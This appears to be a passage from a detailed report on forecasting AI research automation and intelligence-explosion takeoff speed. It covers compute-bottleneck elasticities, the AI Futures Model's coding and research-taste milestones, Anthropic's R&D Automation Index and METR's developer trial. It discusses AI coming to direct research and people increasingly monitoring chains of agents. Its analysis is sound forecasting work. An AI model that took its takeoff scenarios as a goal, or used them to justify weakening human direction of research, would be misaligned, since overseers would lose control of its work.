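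Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A skeptic could reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as AI improves. But Davidson says that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is evidence against a strict bottleneck, although research staff also grew rapidly over that period and may have made up for some of the lost experiments.

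He also argues that most estimates of the elasticity come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff might change it by a factor of thousands. These estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution, perhaps because companies learn to organize production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days. Finally, he argues that AI can improve in many ways, including better data and better tools around existing models, and only one of them needs to avoid the compute bottleneck.

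The objection about extrapolation is sound, but it doesn't favor easy substitution, because the bottleneck could also be worse than the data suggest. Davidson's strongest reason for a higher elasticity is his view of the maximum possible speed of research, which is close to what the elasticity was supposed to determine. The maximum speeds also depend on giving labor and compute equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.71, the maximum is 2.8x if compute has a weight of two-thirds and 16x if it has a weight of one-third.

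Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, equivalent to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the choice within this range matters little until AI labor has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner, since in the table 1,000 times as much labor makes research either 10 or 32 times faster, depending on ρ. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

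*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, appeared a few months later and estimates the elasticity from AI companies' decisions. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the result depends on what they count as the input.

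In the baseline version, the input is research compute. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute goes with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 means that labor can readily replace compute. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computation got cheaper, and companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero elasticity, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't relieve this bottleneck, because they make the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

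The two results have opposite implications for takeoff. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is that r exceeds 1 if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could produce one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

If the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion requires r multiplied by the weight on labor to exceed 1. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, compute has a weight of about two-thirds, so r is cut to about a third of its value. Their central estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. A bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion even when there is no fixed limit on what labor can achieve.

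Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable enough to choose between these cases. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate that depends on this number could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also fragile, because its elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop crosses 1, the line between substitutes and complements, although the margin of error for 0.89 includes 1.

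Chan and colleagues treat the main question, whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, as open. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and further research could improve those predictions. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity through randomized trials rather than inferring it from prices and budgets.

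*TasteVal* (2026) tests a narrower version of the trade. It measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and expresses the result as a compute multiplier, which treats better research as if it were additional compute. Claude Opus 5.0 was tested at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting where it had to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. The multiplier rose with the amount of text generated, so more thinking made up for some experiment compute. But this result comes from only four settings of one model, so it doesn't show whether the gains continue when AI labor grows a thousandfold. The extra thinking also uses chips that a company could otherwise have used for experiments.

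## The AI Futures Model: a speedup calculated from automated coding and research taste

In December 2025, the AI 2027 team replaced its stated multipliers with the AI Futures Model, a simulation that calculates the speedup from two AI skills, coding and research taste. Coding covers all the work of implementing experiments and building the systems they run on. Research taste here includes setting the overall direction of research. Better coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

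The model again uses the automated task share, but only for coding. Research taste is a level of skill, so it can keep rising after AI has automated all the coding.

### One step of the simulation

Each step starts from effective compute, E, which rises with software efficiency, S. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of E. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at some finite level of E. If it leveled off at exactly 100%, people would always keep a few tasks.

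People and AI then divide up the coding. The labor on task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i × A_i,

where H_i is human labor, A_i is the compute that runs AI on the task, and η_i is the labor that a unit of this compute supplies. η_i is zero until E reaches the level the task requires, then grows as a power of E, so AI keeps getting more efficient at tasks it has already taken over. A CES function with ρ at −2 (an elasticity of one-third) combines the tasks into total coding labor, L.

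The model converts L into coding speed by raising it to a power of about 0.5, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. A second CES function combines this coding speed with experiment compute, C, to give the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = [w × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ at about −0.155.

The weight on compute is w, and the elasticity is about 0.87, so compute and coding are slight complements. Finally, research taste, T, multiplies the experiments, and the result raises software efficiency:

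dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β).

As in Forethought's model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Higher S raises E, and the next step begins.

Eli Lifland said on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labor would speed up research by roughly 15x if research taste stayed fixed. The speedups below use a value of w chosen to match that figure. They assume unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks and no change in chips or research taste.

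| Coding tasks AI can do | Coding labor | Coding speed | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x | 1.7x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x | 2.7x |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 15x |

In the AI Futures Model, automating 90% of coding makes software progress less than twice as fast, because much of the added labor is lost when coders work in parallel and experiments still need chips. Most of the possible speedup from automating coding comes after AI can do 99% of coding tasks.

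### The milestones and their speedups

An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In the model, ACs must match the company's present coders working without AI, using at most 5% of the company's compute. This requirement is much weaker than the one AI 2027 set for its superhuman coder.

By the time an AC arrives, AI has nevertheless made coders far more productive, with a coding uplift of 32x in the AI Futures Project's median case. This is because AI will be much better than people at most coding tasks before it masters the last few, and people can concentrate on those few until then. By the calculation above, this uplift makes software progress about 2.7 times faster. The superhuman coder's 30 copies at 30 times the speed would give about 3.8x, compared with the 5x stated in AI 2027. Any help the AI gives with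 taste would raise both calculated figures.

The next two milestones depend on research taste. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the taste of the company's best human researcher, which Lifland originally put at 3.7 times the median researcher's. AI 2027 defines a superintelligent AI researcher as two more 3.7x steps above the best human researcher, so its taste is about 51 times the median researcher's.

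In the model, the speedup at each of these milestones also depends on how good AI has become at coding by then, so the figures below are ranges. Each range runs from the speedup with AC-level coding to the speedup with unlimited coding labor, both with today's chips.

| Milestone | Research taste, relative to the median researcher | Calculated speedup | Speedup stated in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
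| Automated Coder | Estimated separately | 2.7x from coding alone | 5x, for the superhuman coder |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.7x | 9x to 50x | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 51x | 120x to 700x | 250x |

The old multipliers fall inside the new ranges, so the two forecasts differ mainly in how long AI takes to get from one milestone to the next.

Two further milestones cover cognitive work in general. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence has the same definition as in AI 2027. The model estimates these general abilities only roughly from research ability.

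### Research taste in standard deviations

The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution among human researchers. The median researcher's taste is 1x, and that of someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, is 3.7x. Each additional standard deviation therefore makes a researcher's experiments about 1.5 times as valuable.

AI's position on this scale rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. With Lifland's original median values, a tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up about 1.35 standard deviations and makes its research taste 1.8 times better. AI needs about 200 times as much effective compute to go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

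The company's research taste is the average across whoever chooses its experiments, and AI replaces anyone whose taste is worse than its own. When AI reaches the level of the median researcher, it replaces the bottom half, which raises the average by only about 12%. The gain is about 80% when AI is halfway between the median researcher and the best one. When AI matches the best researcher, research is about 3.4 times as productive as it was with people choosing the experiments.

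Kwa, who summarized the model after talking to its creators, doubts that a simple average of research taste captures what the best people contribute. A few of them set the direction for a whole company, so their judgment affects far more than their own experiments. Lifland's team considered other ways to combine people's taste, but they were much more complicated.

Kwa also questions what the scale means beyond the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher would be about nine standard deviations above the median, and Kwa has no idea whether such a researcher would really find ideas 50 times better. Lifland's team has one piece of evidence for the shape of the scale, a survey of 12 people whose answers implied that each standard deviation is worth about the same factor up to the best human. He says to take it with a huge grain of salt, and it can't tell us about AI that is better than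 any respondent has ever seen. (The model also puts a ceiling on taste, which slows its growth at very high levels.)

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Lifland expects a very fast takeoff to come mostly from research taste, because the supply of compute for experiments soon limits the gains from automated coding. The model's central question is therefore whether improvements in taste alone could keep accelerating research if the company got no more chips and its coding didn't improve.

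The answer depends on two numbers, m and β. A tenfold increase in software efficiency improves taste by a factor of 10^m, and achieving it requires the company to increase its accumulated research effort by a factor of 10^β. When m is larger than β, each improvement in taste brings the next one sooner. The AXRP interview presents m > β as the condition for an intelligence explosion from software. The ratio m/β plays the same role as r in Forethought's model, but it includes only improvements in taste.

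Lifland's original medians were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so taste alone falls short. Each doubling of the speedup takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer. He was very unsure of both numbers, though, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

The length of takeoff is extremely sensitive to how quickly taste improves. The table below shows how long taste would take to become 16 times better, starting when software efficiency is improving tenfold every six months. The calculation holds β at 0.315, keeps coding and chips fixed, and leaves out the ceiling on taste. For the later estimates, it scales m in proportion to the values that Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo adopted or kept in 2026.

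| Growth of taste | m | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for taste to improve 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Lifland's 2025 median | 0.124 | 2.9x as long | 80 years |
| Three-quarters of it | 0.186 | 1.6x | 9.8 years |
| Lifland's 2025 median | 0.248 | 1.2x | 3.6 years |
| Lifland's 2026 median | 0.288 | 1.07x | 2.4 years |
| Kokotajlo's 2026 median | 0.375 | 0.89x | 1.3 years |

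If research taste improves half as fast as Lifland thought in 2025, it produces no takeoff in any ordinary sense on its own, but with Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate, it produces one that keeps accelerating. Both men are looking at the same evidence, and nobody has measurements good enough to show which of them is right.

In the full model, the slow cases are less extreme because the company also keeps buying chips and automating coding. With Lifland's original parameters, half of the simulations reach superintelligence within about five years of AC, 43% within three years and 26% within one.

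Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff than the model's five-year median. Lifland's median is two years, and Kokotajlo's was 1.5 years when the model came out. Lifland adjusts the model's result mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute. His adjustment moves the median more than most changes to the parameters would, so the forecast he gives in interviews reflects his judgment as much as the model's output.

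### Which values come from data

The model has 33 parameters. Some come from measurements, but the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

| Input | Lifland's value in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of finding ideas (β) | 0.315 | Fit to software progress since the early or mid-2010s |
| Effective compute that an AC requires | Varies between simulations | Extrapolation of METR's time horizons to a guessed endpoint |
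| Speedup from unlimited coding labor | About 15x, with a 90% range of 2x to 201x | Judgment |
| Taste of the best researcher | 3.7x the median | Mostly surveys |
| Growth of AI's taste | 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase in E | AI's past speed through the human range in other fields |
| Future compute and staff | Slower growth in the 2030s | Forecast |

β has the firmest basis, since the simulation has to reproduce how software actually improved. The growth of taste has a much weaker one, because it assumes that AI will pass through the human range in research taste about as quickly as it did in quite different skills.

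The estimates used to link coding and compute also come from people imagining human researchers with ten times the chips or unlimited coders. Kwa points out that superhuman researchers might learn to run experiments with less compute or coordinate better than people do, and then the formula would not hold at such extreme values.

The original version estimated when an AC would arrive using time horizons, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The team converted the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, extended it to the horizon they thought an AC would need, and set automated coding to 100% at that point. Nobody knows what that horizon is. Lifland's estimate was over a century of human work, which Kokotajlo considered far more than necessary. It is also unclear whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. In METR's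 *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that changing the parameter that controls this could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

When Kwa changed the same parameter slightly, the time from AC to superintelligence also rose, from 2.7 years to over four, because takeoff started later. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model, got a takeoff of the same length when he delayed the AC in a different way, by assuming that horizons currently double more slowly. In the model's forecast, chip supply grows much more slowly by 2040 than it does now, so less new compute is added during a later takeoff.

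### Why the forecast changed from April 2025

With median parameters, the AI 2027 team's earlier model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031. The team attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI that helps with research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
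| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The first two changes are mostly structural. The old model left out experiment compute and the diminishing returns whose omission Lifland described as its error. It also raised the speedup too quickly on the way to the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug and partly because of an optimistic choice about how to interpolate between today and that milestone. The last two changes are to inputs, and the old model could have accommodated them. Structure therefore accounts for up to three of the five years, more than any new evidence about AI.

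The takeoff forecasts differ mostly because of one parameter, m, the growth rate for research taste. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling of the speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times in the new model's median case. To get 0.7 with β unchanged, m would have to be about 0.65, or 2.6 times Lifland's 2025 median. The old forecast implied a growth rate for taste without estimating it separately. When the team had to estimate it for the new model, they chose a much lower value.

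In slow cases, the new structure speeds up takeoff because it lets the supply of chips grow. If software progress stalls, more chips eventually get the company to superintelligence. The new model therefore gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the old one did, although 38% of its takeoffs are still at least as fast as the old median.

Some press coverage overstated the revision. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. Forecasts like these have a long tail of late dates, so the median of a single forecast falls well after its most likely year. The newspapers also took the results on the model's website to be Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's parameters.

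The long tails also make it easy to misread takeoff speed from the published dates. In the AXRP interview, which was published in August 2026 but seems to reflect forecasts from several months earlier, Lifland's median dates for AC and top-expert-dominating AI are about three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years.

### Revisions during 2026

The first revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), brought Kokotajlo's median for AC forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.

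The second revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reduced the model's dependence on time horizons and added two other ways to estimate when an AC will arrive, one from the leading company's revenue and one from coding uplift. The team gives the most weight to coding uplift because the uplift an AC implies is clearer than the time horizon it needs.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coders twice as fast today, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast shortens to 13 months if the present uplift is 4x and lengthens to 33 months if it is 1.2x. It therefore depends on the present uplift, which is hard to measure even for people working at AI companies.

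The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift values. The team acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed.

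Halstead suspects that the model still omits some delays, even though it now simulates training runs, because real AI research has many more steps than its equations. In his own forecast, he gives a 25% chance that such a delay makes takeoff last at least six months. He also caps the length of slow takeoffs, because the model leaves out faster chip production.

After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimates of the growth rate of AI's taste by about 10% and of the best researcher's taste from 3.7x to 4x. Together, these small changes bring taste close to the point where it could accelerate its own improvement, as the earlier table shows. Kokotajlo kept his estimate for the growth of taste because it was already higher.

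### Is taste one skill?

In P-Zero's early results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. In results from Anthropic's fellows program, however, models did worse than human researchers on TASTE, a benchmark that tests judgment about AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

Both findings could be right if taste is more than one skill. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to pursue) from tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it). Tasks whose results can be checked are more likely to test tactical taste. If AI is ahead on tactics and behind on strategy, no single number will describe its taste well, and an average could make AI look ready to replace researchers whose strategic decisions it can't yet make.

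Another objection, from a reader who commented on the model's announcement, is that researchers learn taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that these lessons lose value as the field moves on. In the model, taste depends only on effective compute, so two AIs with the same effective compute have the same taste even if one has far fewer chips for experiments. If the commenter is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow takeoff in two ways, because the AI would run fewer experiments and would have less to learn taste from. The argument applies most strongly late in takeoff, when research would be furthest from the AI's training data.

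The case for modeling taste separately is that better taste can speed up research without more workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines what happens when additional researchers get in each other's way, and notes that AI could still speed up research by developing better taste much faster than people can.

### A simpler model without taste

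Kwa thinks the AI Futures Model is too complex for the available evidence, so he built an alternative with eight parameters. It has a single automated share, f, for all of AI research, and he dropped both time horizons and research taste. Software efficiency grows according to

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where L is now the number of human researchers and C is the company's compute. People do only the tasks AI can't, and AI is never the bottleneck on the tasks it can do. As in the larger model, f rises along a logistic curve with effective compute, but it never reaches 100%.

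In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research during 2032. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's forecast is fairly robust to simplification. This offers some reassurance about the date but not strong independent support, because he took many of his parameter values from other forecasting models or from asking around. He also thinks testing against earlier years is infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

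With the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, α is about 0.21, so automating 99% of research makes software progress only about 2.6 times as fast as it would be with the same people and chips but no AI. Research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of his simulations, but more of that increase comes from growth in compute than from growth in labor.

Kwa says in METR's note that the simpler model can't predict what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. It leaves out research taste, and he says takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. His results therefore support the AI Futures Model on when AI will take over nearly all research, but they don't test its forecast of how long AI would then take to reach superintelligence.

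## Anthropic's R&D Automation Index: measuring the share of research AI leads

Davidson and Kwa both needed to know how much work AI can automate, and both relied heavily on judgment. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measured share for its own research, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index rates how much of the work of developing new models Claude does and how much humans direct it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic wants the public to have this information while the world considers slowing AI development.

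### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic first sampled work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It then grouped the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Epoch AI's shorter list of research tasks illustrates this kind of hierarchy. One of its six main categories, running things, includes monitoring runs, which in turn includes tasks such as spotting a problem in a training run.

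Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model judged its automation level. The levels follow Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5. The last column gives the results for August 2026.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
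| AL1, marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how people work | |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
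| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Anthropic published the 26% figure and said that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Together, these figures imply the range for AL3. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

### How much human time "leads" saves

People still spend some time on tasks at AL4, and they may spend much less time on tasks at AL3 than they did before AI, so the 26% is a poor guide to labor uplift. The calculation below assumes that 26% of the hours people would spend without AI are on tasks now at AL4, 65% on tasks at AL3, and 9% on tasks where AI saves no time. It also assumes that every project needs these tasks in fixed proportions and that nobody has to wait for the AI.

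| Human time still needed at AL4 | Human time still needed at AL3 | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | 1.4x |
| One-fifth | Half | 2.1x |
| One-tenth | One-quarter | 3.6x |
| None | None | 11x |

The first row treats the 26% as the automated share and ignores all other help. The last row treats everything at AL3 or above as fully automated, which contradicts the definition of AL3. The true figure is presumably between the two, but the index doesn't measure how much time each level saves.

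*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of labor uplift, perhaps 10x, with wide uncertainty. Cotra starts from METR's finding that capability growth at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Under the assumptions above, even if tasks at AL4 took no human time, people would need to do the other 74% more than seven times faster to reach 10x. If Cotra is right, most of the uplift probably comes from work that Claude doesn't lead.

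The word "leads" also suggests more authority than the definition requires. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the danger in moving from "collaborates" to "leads" is that AI starts making consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research. But Claude can lead a bug fix without making any such decision. An engineer asks for the fix, Claude finds the cause and writes the code, and the engineer approves it. Whether Claude is gaining control over the direction of research depends on which tasks make up the 26%.

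### What counts as 26% of the work

If the 378 finest-grained categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. If those 98 categories took people half as long, on average, as the others before AI, Claude would lead only 15% of the work measured in hours. If they took twice as long, it would lead 41%.

Equal weights would also make the result depend on how finely someone divides the work. Epoch AI splits a task when its parts might be automated at very different times. It also tried to make especially fine divisions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to try a training method at larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. Equal weights would therefore give these tasks more influence. Merging them into one category would raise AI's measured share without any change in the research.

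Weighting categories by how often they appear in the records could exaggerate AI's share. Someone who spends an afternoon deciding which experiment to run may leave one Slack message, while an agent that fixes 20 small bugs leaves 20 detailed records. Weighting by current working hours would tend to understate AI's share. Amdahl's law calls for the hours each category would take without AI, but someone would have to estimate those for work that people may no longer do by hand.

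### New work changes the list

AI also creates work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People have responded with "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents.

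This work can move the index in either direction. Suppose a list has 100 equally weighted tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If people take on 20 new tasks to monitor agents, Claude's share falls to 22%, even though Claude does as much as before. If the 20 new tasks are instead minor cleanup jobs that Claude leads, its share rises to 38%, even though people have handed over none of their old work.

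Keeping the list fixed avoids these jumps, but a fixed list gradually stops describing the research. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarizing results, which AI researchers might not need to write if they have other ways to share what they know. AI could even make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and then a list based on human work would miss most of what mattered.

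The measured growth since February has the same weakness. If Anthropic used July's categories to rate February's work, the comparison includes tasks that barely existed in February and omits those that had disappeared by July. Calculating the index with both a fixed task list and an updated one would show how much of the growth comes from AI taking over old work.

### Claude's ratings of Claude

Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. Using a separate judge guards against some mistakes, but two Claude models may make the same errors, including about how much a person contributed to a task.

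The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because most of the work is just below it. If the judge wrongly places one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4, the true share of work that Claude leads would be about 19%. The low figure for February is some reassurance, because the same judge making this mistake then would probably have put more than 1% of the work at AL4, unless little of the work had reached AL3.

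Other evidence from Anthropic supports the direction of the trend. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged those sessions too, but Anthropic also reports that its staff had been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year, which is evidence from what people did. Neither measure can confirm the 26% figure for August. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal data, and they could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

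### Why Claude's share of the code is so much higher

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, more than three times the share of research it led in August. The two figures are compatible because the code share leaves out work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. It also includes all code Claude wrote, whether Claude planned the change or an engineer dictated every step. In this respect, it is more like the share of work at AL3 or above, which was also over 90%.

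The code share can also rise without people coding any less, so a share near 90% doesn't by itself show that AI has replaced any human coding. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If engineers had kept writing as much as before and Claude had added the rest, Claude's share would have been 87.5%. But some people did write less, since one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

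Much of the added code may also have little value. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. Kwa's later estimate for Anthropic is above 2x, but it is based on the total amount of code rather than AI's share of it. The automation index is a better measure of how far AI has taken over research, because it covers more of the work and distinguishes between degrees of human control.

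### Todd's extrapolation to the end of 2027

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) He concludes that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

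As a rough check, the table extends the February and August figures in two ways, assuming the February share was exactly 1%. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points each month. An S-shaped (logistic) curve rises fastest around 50% and slows as it approaches 100%.

| Curve | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% | Claude leads 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Early February 2027 | Late November 2027 | Late January 2028 |
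| S-shaped curve | Early October 2026 | Late January 2027 | Late May 2027 |

On the straight line, Claude leads about 70% of the work in mid-2027 and 95% at the end of the year, so Todd's dates require no further acceleration. The S-shaped curve reaches the same levels much sooner. A figure for November 2026 would help choose between them, because the straight line predicts about 39% and the S-shaped curve about 67%.

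The extrapolation is much weaker for full automation. Claude could lead 100% of the work while people still supervised all of it. If supervision took a tenth of the time that people would need without AI, labor uplift would be limited to 10x. Full automation requires AL5, and no measured work had reached that level in August, so there is no trend to extend. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

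The tasks that remain may also be harder than those Claude took over first. Claude was still weak at choosing goals, although its judgment was improving. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. A judge that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion from the company's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment in general.

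Results from outside Anthropic also show a gap between doing most of a task and finishing it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Someone may still have to find and fix what is missing, which can take much of the time the AI saved.

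Claude could well be leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Near-full automation by the end of that year is possible, but the index offers little evidence for it. Todd notes that his dates agree with those from other methods, but METR's assessment covers the same company over much the same period, so it isn't fully independent support. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

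### Using the index in a takeoff model

The index could supply f, the automated share of research tasks, once someone decides which levels count as automated. The August value is zero if only AL5 counts, 26% if AL4 also counts, and over 90% if AL3 does too. None of these values quite fits Davidson's model, because Anthropic measured what Claude was doing rather than what it could readily do. It would be better to keep the levels separate and measure how much human time each one saves.

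The index's change over time could help estimate how quickly f rises with effective compute. In Davidson's default settings, going from 1% to 26% of tasks takes about 170 times as much effective compute. At the 12-fold annual growth implied by Epoch AI's early-2025 data, effective compute would have risen about 3.5-fold between February and August, so automation may need much less additional compute than Davidson assumed. But part of the index's increase could come from staff learning to delegate or from better tools around the models, rather than from more capable models. Using the index's growth directly in Davidson's model would therefore probably make its predicted takeoff too fast.

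The formulas also require the amount of AI labor as an input. The six-to-one ratio that Wilmers and colleagues report is preliminary evidence, but it covers the whole company, and nobody has established how many hours of a researcher's work one hour of an agent's work replaces.

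## Trials and staff surveys of how much AI speeds up work

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves is to time people working with and without it. METR has done this in two trials with software developers. Anthropic has mostly surveyed its staff instead, which is easier but relies on their ability to estimate how fast they would have worked without AI.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which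 took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

Earlier studies of real software projects had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the random assignment.

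The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Expressed as a speed multiplier, their estimate afterward was 1.25, and the measured value was 0.84. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design of the trial, had forecast time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

This result is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is. It also came from a setting that was hard for AI, because the developers knew their code very well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap between what the developers believed and their measured times is still relevant, because staff surveys rely on the same kind of judgment.

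### When developers no longer wanted to work without AI

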